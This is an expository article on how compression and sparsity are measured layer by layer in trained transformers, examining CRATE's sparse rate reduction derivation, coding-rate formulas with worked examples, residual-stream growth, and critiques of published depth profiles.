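# Layer-wise measures of compression and sparsity in trained transformers, and whether they rise with depth

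## What is measured inside a transformer, and what a trend across depth means

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models and many image models. It consists of a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer turns one set of vectors into another of the same shape. Researchers compute a number at every layer, and the series from the first layer to the last is a depth profile. Measures of compression estimate how many bits, directions or dimensions it takes to describe the vectors at a layer. Measures of sparsity record how few of the network's units are active for a given input.

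Some researchers report that compression and sparsity both rise from the first layer to the last. The claim is clearest for CRATE, a transformer-like network whose designers derived each layer as a step towards compressed and sparse representations. The pattern is less consistent in ordinary transformers, where a model can look most compressed in its middle layers and two measures with the same name can move in opposite directions. Understanding these differences requires knowing where in the network the researcher took each measurement and over which vectors.

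### The path of a token's vector

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a learned vector for each. In an image model, patches of the picture take the place of tokens. Each token then carries a vector through the layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) named this vector the residual stream. Its width ranges from hundreds of coordinates in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Every layer has two blocks, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward network). Each block computes an output from the stream and adds it back. At any depth, the stream is therefore the token's original vector plus the outputs of all earlier blocks.

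Attention moves information between tokens. For each token it computes weights over other tokens (in a GPT-style model, only the token itself and those before it), takes a weighted sum of their transformed vectors, and writes that sum to the stream. The MLP handles each token on its own. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write it, leaving out constant terms, as

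$$\text{MLP}(x) = g(x W_{\text{in}})\, W_{\text{out}}$$

The matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ maps the stream vector to a longer vector, typically four times as long. Applying the nonlinear function $g$ to each entry gives the MLP hidden activations, which $W_{\text{out}}$ maps back to the width of the stream.

The remaining component is normalization. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned gain and offset to each coordinate. Many recent models use a variant, RMSNorm, that skips the subtraction. Early transformers normalized at the output of each block, while modern ones normalize at the input, a design known as pre-norm. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write layer $l$ of a pre-norm model as

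$$a_l = \text{Attention}(\text{Norm}(h_l)), \qquad \hat{h}_l = h_l + a_l$$

$$m_l = \text{MLP}(\text{Norm}(\hat{h}_l)), \qquad h_{l+1} = \hat{h}_l + m_l$$

Here $h_l$ is the residual stream. The normalization acts only on the copy that the block reads, and the stream itself passes on unnormalized.

### Where to measure, and over which vectors

Researchers can measure the stream $h_l$, which holds the accumulated sum, or the block outputs $a_l$ and $m_l$, which each hold only what one block adds. They can also measure the hidden activations inside the MLP, which never enter the stream directly.

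The result depends on where the measurement is taken. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) computed an entropy, which is low when a few directions dominate, after every step inside the layers. The outputs of the blocks showed only mild compression, and the entropy dropped markedly after they were added to the residual stream. So "layer 12 is highly compressed" can be true of the residual stream at layer 12 without being true of what layer 12 computed.

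The residual stream can be measured at several points in a layer, such as after the attention block or after the MLP. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) uses one measurement point per layer plus one for the initial vectors, 29 in all, for GPT-J, which runs its attention and MLP blocks in parallel. For ModernBERT, which runs them in sequence, it uses two per layer plus two. Layer numbers from different papers may not correspond, and plots often use percentage of depth instead.

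Measures also differ in which vectors they use. A sparsity count needs only one token's vector, though researchers usually average the count over many tokens. Compression measures need a collection of vectors, most commonly the token matrix, which has one row for each token of a single input. Skean and colleagues call the entropy of this matrix prompt entropy. They also average each input's token vectors into one, stack these averages from many inputs, and call the entropy of that stack dataset entropy. A third option is to take a single token's vector from each of many inputs. The experiments in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) did this with 262,144 sentences and the model Llama 3.2 1B, at token positions 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024. For a fixed position, deeper layers had higher entropy.

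That result does not refute a finding that token matrices compress. Suppose a layer writes the topic of a text into every one of its tokens. The tokens within each text become more alike, so the token matrix needs fewer directions, while vectors from different texts may move further apart. Compression rises over one set and falls over the other, at the same layer. (The entropy in the autoencoder experiments also comes from a different estimator, so the choice of set need not account for the whole difference.)

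### Singular values, rank and basis in two dimensions

Most compression measures start from the singular values of a matrix. Suppose a model has width two, so that each token's vector is a point in the plane, and four tokens lie at (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). These points are spread mostly along the rising diagonal. Their squared distances from the origin, measured along that diagonal, add up to 18 + 18 + 0 + 0 = 36. Along the falling diagonal, which is perpendicular to the first, they add up to 0 + 0 + 2 + 2 = 4. The square roots of these sums, 6 and 2, are the singular values of the token matrix. In higher dimensions, the first singular value comes from the direction with the largest sum, and each later one comes from the direction with the largest sum among those perpendicular to all the earlier directions.

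Rank is the number of singular values above zero. It is 2 here, and it would be 1 if all four points lay on the rising diagonal. A slight spread in some direction adds as much to rank as a large one. Finer measures use each direction's share of the total, which is 36/40 or 90% for the rising diagonal and 10% for the other. A set with an even split would also have rank 2 but would be less compressed. Distances are measured from the origin, not the centre of the cloud, so points clustered far from the origin also have one dominant singular value.

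A basis is the set of axes used to write down coordinates. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes the coordinates of the four points to (4.24, 0), (−4.24, 0), (0, −1.41) and (0, 1.41). The points themselves haven't moved, and the singular values are still 6 and 2, but four of the eight coordinates are now zero, whereas none were before. Sparsity therefore depends on the choice of axes, and a count of zeros is meaningful only when there is a reason to use those particular axes.

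Individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning in principle. One could rotate the stream, adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and have the same model in different coordinates. Researchers therefore say that the stream has no privileged basis. The MLP's hidden activations do have one, because the activation function $g$ acts on each unit separately, and a rotation before $g$ would change the output. Ferrando and colleagues note that this makes single hidden units more likely to carry a meaning of their own. It is also a good reason to count zeros in the hidden activations rather than in the stream.

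Trained models do not fully follow this principle. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) examined a model with 200 million parameters and a stream of width 1,280. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value at least once. A random rotation removed the heavy tails, so the large values were aligned with the axes. Models trained with random rotations between the stream and the blocks performed just as well, which suggests that this alignment is a side effect of training rather than something the model needs. The researchers suspect the cause is Adam, the training algorithm, which scales its updates separately for each coordinate, but they do not claim to have settled the question.

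Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) report in *Transformer Dynamics* that activations in the residual stream grow denser over the layers. This finding concerns the coordinates of the stream, so the hidden units of the MLPs could still become sparser in the same model.

### Which direction counts as a rise

For most of the measures in later sections, a lower value means more compression. The coding rate estimates the number of bits needed to store a set of vectors to a fixed precision. Matrix entropy is low when the vectors lie mostly along a few directions, and effective rank expresses this concentration as a number of directions. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within a small region of the surface on which the vectors lie. Sparsity rises as the share of nonzero units falls.

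| Measure | Value that means more compression or sparsity | Effect of rotating the axes | Effect of doubling every vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding rate | Lower | None | Raises it |
| Matrix entropy, effective rank | Lower | None | None |
| Intrinsic dimension | Lower | None | None |
| Share of nonzero units | Lower | Can change it | None for exact zeros; can raise it if "zero" means "below a fixed cutoff" |

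### Shapes of a profile, and three comparisons

Some measures rise steadily with depth. Skean and colleagues found that in several vision transformers, including the standard ViT, measures of how well a representation withstands small changes to the input increased all the way through the network. Entropy in language models often doesn't rise steadily. In Pythia, a family of open language models, it falls to a minimum in the middle layers and then recovers. Entropy stays high throughout BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, and Mamba, which is not a transformer, has a flatter curve than Pythia. In *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026), the entropy of Llama 3.1 8B starts high, drops sharply after the first layer, and then climbs to a peak around layer 27.

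When entropy forms a valley, whether compression rises with depth depends on which layers one compares. Compression rises from the first layer to the middle and then falls, so comparing the first layer with the last may show almost no change. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tracks both entropy and anisotropy, the share of the total that belongs to the largest singular value (90% in the example above). Anisotropy is high where entropy is low, so a peak in anisotropy and a valley in entropy over the same layers are the same observation.

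A profile can also change only at its ends. If ten layers have entropies of 8, then 5 eight times, then 3, a fitted straight line slopes downward even though seven of the nine steps are flat. The first and last layers have specialized functions because they sit next to the input vectors and the output predictions. A trend that disappears when those layers are excluded is weak evidence for gradual improvement.

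"Depth" can mean a layer's position or the number of layers in a model. In *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) trained models of 12, 16, 24 and 32 layers and found that last-layer variance (the spread of a vector's coordinates) grows with the number of layers. This result compares the final layers of four models, so it doesn't show how variance changes from layer to layer within one model.

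Compression can also be compared across training, and in Pythia the trends across depth, model size and training differ. Skean and colleagues found that the entropy valley was deeper in larger Pythia models, over a range from 14 million to 1 billion parameters. During training, entropy fell steadily in the middle layers, while the earliest layers changed little after an initial phase. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the valley appears at about step 1,000 of 143,000. So Pythia's middle layers compress more in larger models than in smaller ones, and more in trained models than in untrained ones. But compression doesn't increase with every layer, because entropy rises again towards the end. An untrained model also has a depth profile, and any trend already present in it comes from the architecture rather than from learning.

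### The stream grows

The clearest such trend is in the residual stream, whose vectors usually get longer with depth in pre-norm models. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a baseline for this growth. If every update has length 1 and the updates are independent with no preferred direction, the expected squared length after $L$ updates is $L$, so the length is about $\sqrt{L}$. A 32-layer model makes 64 updates, two per layer. Ignoring the initial vector, its stream would have a length of about 4 after layer 8 and about 8 at the end.

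Real updates are not independent of the stream, since every block takes the stream as its input. The squared length after adding an update $u$ to a stream $h$ is

$$\|h + u\|^2 = \|h\|^2 + \|u\|^2 + 2\,h \cdot u$$

The stream shrinks only if $u$ points against $h$ strongly enough for the last term to outweigh $\|u\|^2$. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) states that addition alone biases the stream towards growth unless updates systematically oppose it. Csordás and colleagues found that updates in much of the first half of Llama 3.1 70B point partly against the stream, but they still observed rapid growth overall. The rate of growth is less settled. Muhtar and colleagues describe variance as growing sub-exponentially, while a theorem they borrow assumes exponential growth.

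Gemma 7B is an exception. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that its vectors start out very long, and that most shrink before growing again in the late layers. Some designers deliberately suppress the growth. The model in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) divides the sum of the first $n$ updates by $\sqrt{n}$, which would keep the length constant in the idealized case above. *LayerRoPE* (2026) lists other remedies, such as shrinking each block's normalized input by a factor that depends on the layer's position.

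The growth of the residual stream affects how much a late layer can change it. In Llama 3.1 70B, the blocks' outputs grow more slowly than the stream, and from about the middle of the network each layer's contribution is small relative to the stream, except in the last few layers. Measurements of the stream at neighbouring layers therefore share most of their content. A long flat stretch in a profile may mean only that its layers added little, and forty points on a smooth curve amount to far fewer than forty independent observations.

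Growth in activations with depth also distorts any measure that depends on scale. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah saw outliers increase through the model, but they used a fixed cutoff of 6, so some increase would occur even if all coordinates grew in proportion. Growth similarly distorts measures that count a unit as inactive below a fixed value. Uniform growth does not affect matrix entropy, which uses shares of the total, but matrix entropy is distorted when one token's vector grows far more than the rest, as happens with the massive activations of many language models. Measuring after normalization removes most differences in length between tokens, so it can give a different profile for the same layers.

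The coding rate is the measure most sensitive to vector length, because its precision is fixed. Once vectors are large compared with that precision, doubling their length adds about one bit per vector for every direction in use. In the idealized 32-layer model, the vectors in the residual stream double in length between layer 8 and the end. The coding rate would rise accordingly, and compression would appear to fall, even if the arrangement of the vectors had not changed.

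## Coding rate and the claim that each layer compresses and sparsifies

The claim that layers steadily compress and sparsify their input comes from work on CRATE (Coding RAte reduction TransformEr). In *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) defined a formula that scores how good a representation is and built a network in which each layer takes an approximate step towards a better score. They call CRATE a white box because each layer has a stated mathematical purpose. After training it on images, they checked layer by layer whether two of the formula's terms improved.

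### The coding rate of a token matrix

Yu and colleagues write the token matrix with one column per token, so $Z$ has $d$ rows (the width of the model) and $N$ columns. Its coding rate is

$$R(Z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\left(I + \frac{d}{N\varepsilon^2}\, Z Z^\top\right)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the precision, the size of error one is willing to accept when reading a vector back from storage. With natural logarithms the result is in nats, and 0.693 nats make one bit. The formula estimates the code length per token for vectors that come from a single bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud centred on the origin. Roughly, it is the logarithm of the number of cells of size $\varepsilon$ that fit into the region the cloud fills.

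In terms of the singular values $\sigma_i$ of the token matrix, the same quantity is

$$R(Z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \log\left(1 + \frac{d\,\sigma_i^2}{N\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

Each direction adds its own term to the rate, and the term is close to zero if the vectors barely spread in that direction relative to $\varepsilon$. For a fixed sum of squared singular values, the rate is highest when they are all equal. The four points in the earlier example had squared singular values of 36 and 4, which gives 2.02 nats at $\varepsilon = 1$. An even split of 20 and 20 would give 2.40 nats, and a single direction holding all 40 would give 1.52 nats.

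The rate grows with vector length, so it can rise even when tokens collapse onto a single direction. Take two tokens in a model of width two, again with $\varepsilon = 1$. If they are perpendicular and have length 1, then $ZZ^\top$ is the identity matrix and the rate is ½ log 4, or 0.693 nats. If they are identical and have length 1, one singular value is zero and the rate drops to ½ log 3, or 0.549. But two identical tokens of length 2 have a rate of ½ log 9, or 1.099, which is higher than the perpendicular pair's rate even though they occupy only one direction.

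The choice of precision $\varepsilon$ also matters. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the perpendicular and identical pairs of unit vectors have rates of 4.62 and 2.65 nats. At $\varepsilon = 10$, the rates are 0.00995 and 0.00990 nats, so the measure is nearly the same for both pairs.

### Sparse rate reduction

CRATE's designers did not want a low coding rate overall. They model the tokens as a mixture of several flat clouds, each lying in its own subspace (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent through the origin). A matrix $U_k$ with $p$ perpendicular columns of unit length spans subspace $k$, and $U_k^\top Z$ holds the tokens' coordinates within it. The within-subspace coding rate adds up the rates of these projections over all $K$ subspaces:

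$$R^c(Z; U_{[K]}) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} R(U_k^\top Z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\det\left(I + \beta\,(U_k^\top Z)^\top (U_k^\top Z)\right), \qquad \beta = \frac{p}{N\varepsilon^2}$$

On this view, a good representation has a high $R$, so that the tokens as a whole stay diverse, and a low $R^c$, so that they take few bits to describe once the subspaces are known. The difference $R - R^c$ is the rate reduction. Earlier versions required a label that assigned each vector to a group. CRATE replaces these labels with subspaces that the network learns.

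Rate reduction has no preferred axes, because rotating the tokens and the subspaces together changes neither term. To obtain zeros, Yu and colleagues therefore add a penalty on $\|Z\|_0$, the number of nonzero entries in the token matrix. The full objective, sparse rate reduction, is to maximize

$$R(Z) - R^c(Z; U_{[K]}) - \lambda \|Z\|_0$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Dividing $\|Z\|_0$ by $dN$, the number of entries, gives the nonzero share, which is the sparsity measure in their depth profiles.

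To see how the terms interact in the two-token example, suppose there are two subspaces, the horizontal and vertical axes, so that $p = 1$ and $\beta = ½$.

| Position of the two tokens | $R$ | $R^c$ | $R - R^c$ | Nonzero share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One on each axis, length 1 | 0.693 | 0.405 | 0.288 | 50% |
| Both at the same point on one axis, length 1 | 0.549 | 0.347 | 0.203 | 50% |
| Both at the same point halfway between the axes, length 1 | 0.549 | 0.405 | 0.144 | 100% |
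| Both at the same point on one axis, length 2 | 1.099 | 0.805 | 0.294 | 50% |

Moving the identical pair from between the axes onto one of them lowers $R^c$ and halves the nonzero share, as intended. But collapsing the perpendicular pair onto one axis also lowers $R^c$, from 0.405 to 0.347, while the rate reduction gets worse, so $R^c$ can fall even as the objective worsens. Length also distorts the comparison. The collapsed pair of length 2 has a slightly higher rate reduction than the perpendicular pair of length 1, though at equal lengths the perpendicular pair has a much higher one (0.511 against 0.294 at length 2).

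Compression in this sense differs from neural collapse, where a classifier's final vectors for each class gather around a single point. Yu and colleagues argue in a longer version of the paper, subtitled *Compression Is All There Is?*, that their objective conflicts with this collapse because it favours tokens that spread out within their subspaces.

### From a gradient step to attention

Maximizing the objective directly takes a lot of computation, so each CRATE layer works in two steps. An attention block first moves the tokens to lower $R^c$, then a sparse-coding block, which replaces the MLP, handles the other two terms. The tokens are $Z^\ell$ when they enter layer $\ell$, $Z^{\ell+1/2}$ after the attention block and $Z^{\ell+1}$ after the sparse-coding block.

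The attention block starts from the gradient of $R^c$, the direction of steepest increase:

$$\nabla R^c(Z) = \beta\sum_{k=1}^{K} U_k U_k^\top Z\left(I + \beta\,(U_k^\top Z)^\top(U_k^\top Z)\right)^{-1}$$

A gradient step of size $\kappa$ replaces $Z$ with $Z - \kappa\nabla R^c(Z)$. The inverse matrix makes each token's move depend on its similarity to the other tokens. It is also costly, because every subspace needs an inverse of its own. ReduNet, an earlier network by some of the same researchers, took gradient steps on the rate reduction, and they could verify it only on small datasets. CRATE avoids the inverse through three simplifications:

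1. For a small matrix $A$, the inverse $(I + A)^{-1}$ is close to $I - A$, the first-order part of what mathematicians call the Neumann series. For a single number $a = 0.1$ the exact value is 0.909 and the approximation 0.9. For $a = 2$ they are 0.333 and −1, so the approximation even has the wrong sign. It turns the gradient into $\beta\sum_k U_kU_k^\top Z - \beta^2\sum_k U_k(U_k^\top Z)(U_k^\top Z)^\top(U_k^\top Z)$.

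2. The product $(U_k^\top Z)^\top(U_k^\top Z)$ holds the inner product of every pair of projected tokens. Yu and colleagues replace it with its softmax, which turns each column into positive weights that sum to one. They want each token to draw on tokens from its own subspace, and the softmax gives the most weight to the most similar tokens. This is a design choice more than a numerical approximation, since inner products can be negative and of any size.

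3. The sum $\sum_k U_kU_k^\top Z$ is close to $Z$ if the subspaces are nearly perpendicular to one another and the tokens lie near them. Yu and colleagues assume both, and they also assume tokens of unit length.

The step then becomes

$$Z^{\ell+1/2} \approx (1 - \kappa\beta)\,Z^\ell + \kappa\beta\,\text{MSSA}(Z^\ell)$$

$$\text{MSSA}(Z) = \beta\sum_{k=1}^{K} U_k\,(U_k^\top Z)\,\text{softmax}\left((U_k^\top Z)^\top (U_k^\top Z)\right)$$

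Multi-head subspace self-attention (MSSA) has the form of ordinary attention, with one head per subspace. An ordinary head has separate query and key matrices, which determine the weights between tokens, and a value matrix, which determines what information moves between them. In CRATE, each head uses a single matrix $U_k^\top$ for all three.

The network that Yu and colleagues trained departs from this formula in two further ways. First, it gives the incoming tokens a weight of 1 instead of $1 - \kappa\beta$, which removes the part of the gradient step that shrinks them. The block therefore computes $Z^\ell + \text{MSSA}(Z^\ell)$, like the residual addition in a standard transformer. In the earlier example of two identical tokens of length 1 on one axis, $R^c$ starts at 0.347. An exact gradient step with $\kappa = 1$ shortens the tokens to 0.75 and lowers $R^c$ to 0.223. Adding MSSA at full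 weight instead lengthens them to 1.5 and raises $R^c$ to 0.589.

The trained network also replaces the factor $\beta[U_1, \dots, U_K]$ in front of the attention output with a free matrix $W$. Since $W$ can have any sign, training could restore the missing shrinkage, but the derivation doesn't guarantee that it will. CRATE-Base, one of four model sizes, reached 70.8% accuracy on ImageNet with the free matrix and 63.3% with the attention operator as derived. The depth profiles therefore come from a model whose attention differs noticeably from a gradient step on $R^c$.

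There is a second argument for the softmax, which comes from removing noise. Suppose a single token $x$ is the sum of a clean vector from one of the subspaces and random noise of size $\sigma$. If the noise is small and the clouds satisfy a normalization condition, the best estimate of the clean vector is approximately

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, U_k U_k^\top x, \qquad w = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{\|U_1^\top x\|^2}{2\sigma^2}, \dots, \frac{\|U_K^\top x\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

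This moves the token towards the subspace in which it already has the largest component. The formula resembles attention, but its softmax runs over subspaces, while the softmax in CRATE runs over tokens. With only one token, a softmax over tokens always equals 1, so CRATE's block adds up the projections onto all subspaces with equal weight. Yu and colleagues call this difference minor, but if the projections sum to the original token, as they assume, the block would return a single noisy token unchanged except for its scale.

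### From sparse coding to the MLP

The attention step leaves two terms, $\lambda\|Z\|_0 - R(Z)$, which the second block should make small. The gradient of $R$ requires another matrix inverse, so Yu and colleagues avoid computing it. They instead assume a square matrix $D$, the dictionary, whose columns have unit length and are nearly perpendicular. They then look for a sparse $Z^{\ell+1}$ such that $Z^{\ell+1/2} = DZ^{\ell+1}$, which writes each token as a combination of a few dictionary columns. Multiplying by $D$ barely changes the singular values, so this step keeps $R$ about the same, although the objective calls for raising it.

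Finding the combination with the fewest nonzero entries is a hard problem. The standard remedy replaces the count of nonzero entries with the sum of their absolute values and allows some reconstruction error. Yu and colleagues also require the entries to be nonnegative:

$$\min_{Z \ge 0}\ \lambda\|Z\|_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\left\|Z^{\ell+1/2} - DZ\right\|_F^2$$

An established method, the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA), solves this problem by repeating a simple update many times. A CRATE layer performs the update once:

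$$Z^{\ell+1} = \text{ReLU}\left(Z^{\ell+1/2} + \eta D^\top\left(Z^{\ell+1/2} - DZ^{\ell+1/2}\right) - \eta\lambda\mathbf{1}\right)$$

The term with $D$ reduces the reconstruction error, with step size $\eta$. The last term subtracts a small threshold $\eta\lambda$ from every entry, and ReLU then replaces any negative entries with zero.

The threshold accounts for little of this sparsity. In the default settings $\eta$ and $\lambda$ are both 0.1, so the threshold is 0.01. The block's inputs are normalized tokens, whose coordinates have a standard deviation of about 1 at the start of training. If those coordinates are normally distributed, only about 0.4% of them lie between 0 and 0.01, while half are negative and become zero regardless of the threshold. A nonzero share far below one half must therefore come mainly from what the network learns, and only slightly from the explicit penalty. Accuracy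 also barely depends on $\lambda$. Lowering it to 0.02 left CRATE-Base at 70.8%, and raising it to 0.5 gave 70.5%.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the route through sparse coding is heuristic. They offer a stricter derivation for a special case in which the tokens have unit length and are all perpendicular to one another. It leads to a similar update,

$$Z^{\ell+1} = \text{ReLU}\left(\left(1 + \frac{4}{9(1+\alpha)}\right)D^\top Z^{\ell+1/2} - \frac{4\lambda}{9\alpha}\mathbf{1}\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{d}{N\varepsilon^2}$$

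A model with this version reached 68.6% accuracy, compared with 70.8% for the default. The version assumes that tokens are perpendicular, which is demanding because perpendicular tokens of equal length already have the highest possible $R$ for that length. The assumption does not hold for a layer whose input tokens have much in common.

Unlike an ordinary MLP, the resulting block does not expand token vectors to a wider hidden layer, and its output replaces the residual stream instead of being added to it. Because that output passes through a ReLU, every token vector leaving a CRATE layer has no negative entries and can contain exact zeros. The ReLU acts on each coordinate of the stream, which gives the stream a privileged basis and makes counting its zeros meaningful. In an ordinary ReLU transformer, the zeros occur in the MLP's hidden activations, so the share of nonzero entries describes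 a different part of the network than it does in CRATE.

### The measured profiles

To test whether trained layers behave as designed, Yu and colleagues took CRATE models they had trained to classify labelled photographs from ImageNet-1K and ran images from that dataset through them. At each layer, they computed $R^c$ on the output of the attention block and the nonzero share on the output of the sparse-coding block. They computed both measures separately for each image and averaged the results over 1,000 images, so the measures describe the patches within an image and not how the vectors of different images relate to one another.

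In CRATE-Small, $R^c$ and the share of nonzero entries both fall with depth "in most cases". Yu and colleagues don't count the layers that break the pattern, and they describe the direction of the profiles but give no values or slopes. Their result therefore supports a general downward trend, but not an improvement at every layer.

The one exception they discuss is the last layer, where the nonzero share rises, meaning the representation becomes less sparse. They attribute this to the linear classifier that follows, which has to mix features to predict a class, and they suggest that different classes share some features. They do not test this explanation, and the network's design suggests another. The classifier reads only the class token, an extra token that accompanies the image patches. The last layer's output for the patch tokens cannot affect the prediction, so training does not directly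 constrain those vectors, even though they make up nearly all of the average. Measuring the class token separately would help decide between the two explanations.

The trend holds across model sizes, from CRATE-Tiny with 6.09 million parameters to CRATE-Large with 77.64 million. Yu and colleagues say that models with more layers tend to optimize the two measures more effectively, but their models also differ in width and number of heads, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of layers. Values of $R^c$ are also hard to compare across sizes, because $R^c$ is a sum over heads and depends on the width of each. The nonzero share is easier to compare because it has the same scale in every model.

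The layers of an untrained model do little to improve either measure, but they improve both much more as training proceeds. The architecture alone therefore does not produce the profiles. ReLU would create zeros in an untrained network too, but the network has to learn to increase their share from layer to layer. Yu and colleagues name the model as CRATE-Small in their text but as CRATE-Base in the caption of the plot.

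Heatmaps of CRATE-Tiny's token matrices, each showing a 50-by-50 excerpt from one of its 12 layers, are consistent with the sparsity trend. Yu and colleagues observe that the matrices also become closer to low-rank with depth, and they interpret this as the tokens approaching linear subspaces. Low rank could equally mean that the tokens are losing diversity, which would lower $R$. The layer-wise experiment leaves out $R$, the term that discourages collapse, so it cannot show that sparse rate reduction as a whole improves with depth.

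The sparsity evidence has a similar gap because the profiles do not include reconstruction error. Sparse coding is useful only if the dictionary can still reconstruct the input, and a layer can also reduce its nonzero entries by discarding information. CRATE's accuracy shows that enough information survives to classify images, which is a weaker requirement than reconstructing the input. CRATE-Base reached 70.8%, close to the 72.4% that ViT-Small, an ordinary vision transformer of similar size, reached under the same training.

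### Each layer has its own subspaces

The value of $R^c$ depends on the subspaces as well as the tokens. In the longer version of the paper, Yu and colleagues evaluate each layer against its own subspaces, writing the measure as $R^c(Z^{\ell+1/2} \mid U^\ell_{[K]})$. They explain that every layer changes the distribution of the tokens, so the next layer needs a new codebook. This is a sensible way to build the network, but it makes the depth profile hard to interpret, because a change in $R^c$ from one layer to the next may come partly from the change in subspaces.

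$R^c$ can vary widely with the choice of subspaces even when the tokens stay the same. For two identical tokens of length 1 on the horizontal axis, $R^c$ is 0.347 when measured against the horizontal and vertical axes, and 0.405 against the two diagonals. It is 0.693 if both subspaces coincide with the horizontal axis, because the sum counts the same tokens twice. It is zero against the vertical axis alone, since the tokens have no component in that direction.

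In a trained CRATE-Tiny, the subspaces of different heads overlap less in later layers. Yu and colleagues suggest that this reflects tokens that are easier to separate. But a smaller overlap can reduce $R^c$ by itself, as in the drop from 0.693 to 0.347 above. The scale of the learned matrices may also affect $R^c$. In the published pseudocode, $U_k$ is an ordinary linear layer, with no constraint keeping its columns perpendicular or at unit length. Unless one normalizes these matrices first, a layer with larger entries will have a higher $R^c$ for the same tokens.

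Changes in the length of token vectors also make the profile harder to interpret. CRATE normalizes each block's input tokens, but with a learned gain for every coordinate, and $R^c$ is measured on the sum that leaves the attention block, whose length can differ from layer to layer. A fall in $R^c$ across layers might therefore reflect more compact tokens, better-fitting subspaces, shorter vectors or some mixture of these.

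One remedy would be to evaluate all layers against a single fixed set of subspaces, with all tokens scaled to the same length. Another would be to compare $R^c$ before and after an attention block, using that layer's subspaces both times. The second is closer to the derivation, which concerns the change from $Z^\ell$ to $Z^{\ell+1/2}$ within one layer. The published profile instead compares $Z^{\ell+1/2}$ with the same point in the next layer, and a sparse-coding step, another attention step and a new set of subspaces separate the two points. The profile could therefore slope downward even if attention increased $R^c$ at every layer, and later researchers found that the attention step can increase it.

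The nonzero share does not have this problem, because counting zeros requires no learned parameters and does not depend on scale. So the evidence that CRATE's representations become sparser with depth is stronger than the evidence that they become more compressed.

### Ordinary transformers

An appendix to the longer paper also measures compression and sparsity in the ordinary vision transformer, ViT. Unlike a CRATE head, a ViT head has no single $U_k$, so computing $R^c$ requires choosing the query, key or value matrix to define the subspace. ViT also applies no ReLU to its residual stream, so the coordinates there are almost never exactly zero. Getting a useful share of nonzero coordinates therefore requires a cutoff or a measurement elsewhere in the network. Differences between the ViT and CRATE profiles could come from these choices as well as from the architecture.

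The published CRATE profiles also come mainly from image classifiers. Yu and colleagues trained CRATE on text too, where it performed somewhat worse than standard models. On OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, a 60-million-parameter CRATE model had a prediction loss of 3.37, compared with 3.04 for a 64-million-parameter GPT-2 model (lower is better). Even good results on text would not by themselves show that the layers compress text representations step by step.

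*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026), by members of the same group, makes the much broader claim that transformers and two older families of image networks, ResNets and convolutional networks, can all be interpreted as optimization algorithms that improve compression with each iteration. The derivation of CRATE supports part of this claim, since a gradient step on a coding rate can produce a block much like attention after several substitutions. But a standard transformer lacks the shared query, key and value matrix on which that derivation relies, and its training objective contains no coding rate, so whether its trained layers reduce one is an empirical question.

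The second version of the book, dated March 2026, adds a derivation of CRATE for sequential data such as text, where each token can use information only from itself and earlier tokens. In the earlier text experiments, Yu and colleagues used the attention block derived for unordered sets of tokens and masked out later tokens.

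## Whether CRATE's layers optimize what they were designed to optimize

Yu and colleagues tracked compression and sparsity across layers but did not test whether the attention block lowers $R^c$ within a layer. Hu, Zou and Xu (2024) tested this in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models* and found that the simplest form of the block raises $R^c$. They also measured the whole objective in full networks. Untrained layers mostly improved it and training made it worse, which conflicts with Yu and colleagues' report.

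### Why the attention step raises the coding rate

$R^c$ is a sum over directions. Take one singular value $\sigma$ of the projected tokens $U_k^\top Z$ and write $s = \beta\sigma^2$, with $\beta$ as before. That direction contributes ½ log(1 + s), so compressing means making $s$ smaller. Hu and colleagues expand the logarithm to second order:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1+s) \approx \frac{s}{2} - \frac{s^2}{4}$$

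A gradient step on the first term pulls the tokens towards the origin. A gradient step on the second term, $-s^2/4$, becomes the attention output once the softmax replaces the raw inner products. CRATE omits the first term and adds the attention output to the incoming tokens. But descending on $-s^2/4$ increases $s$, and therefore also increases the true contribution, ½ log(1 + s).

The two-term expansion is a lower bound on the true value, but it is loose unless $s$ is small. At $s = 0.1$ it gives 0.0475 and the true value is 0.0477, while at $s = 3$ it gives −0.75 and the true value is 0.693. Since the bound falls without limit as $s$ grows, lowering it can increase the real coding rate.

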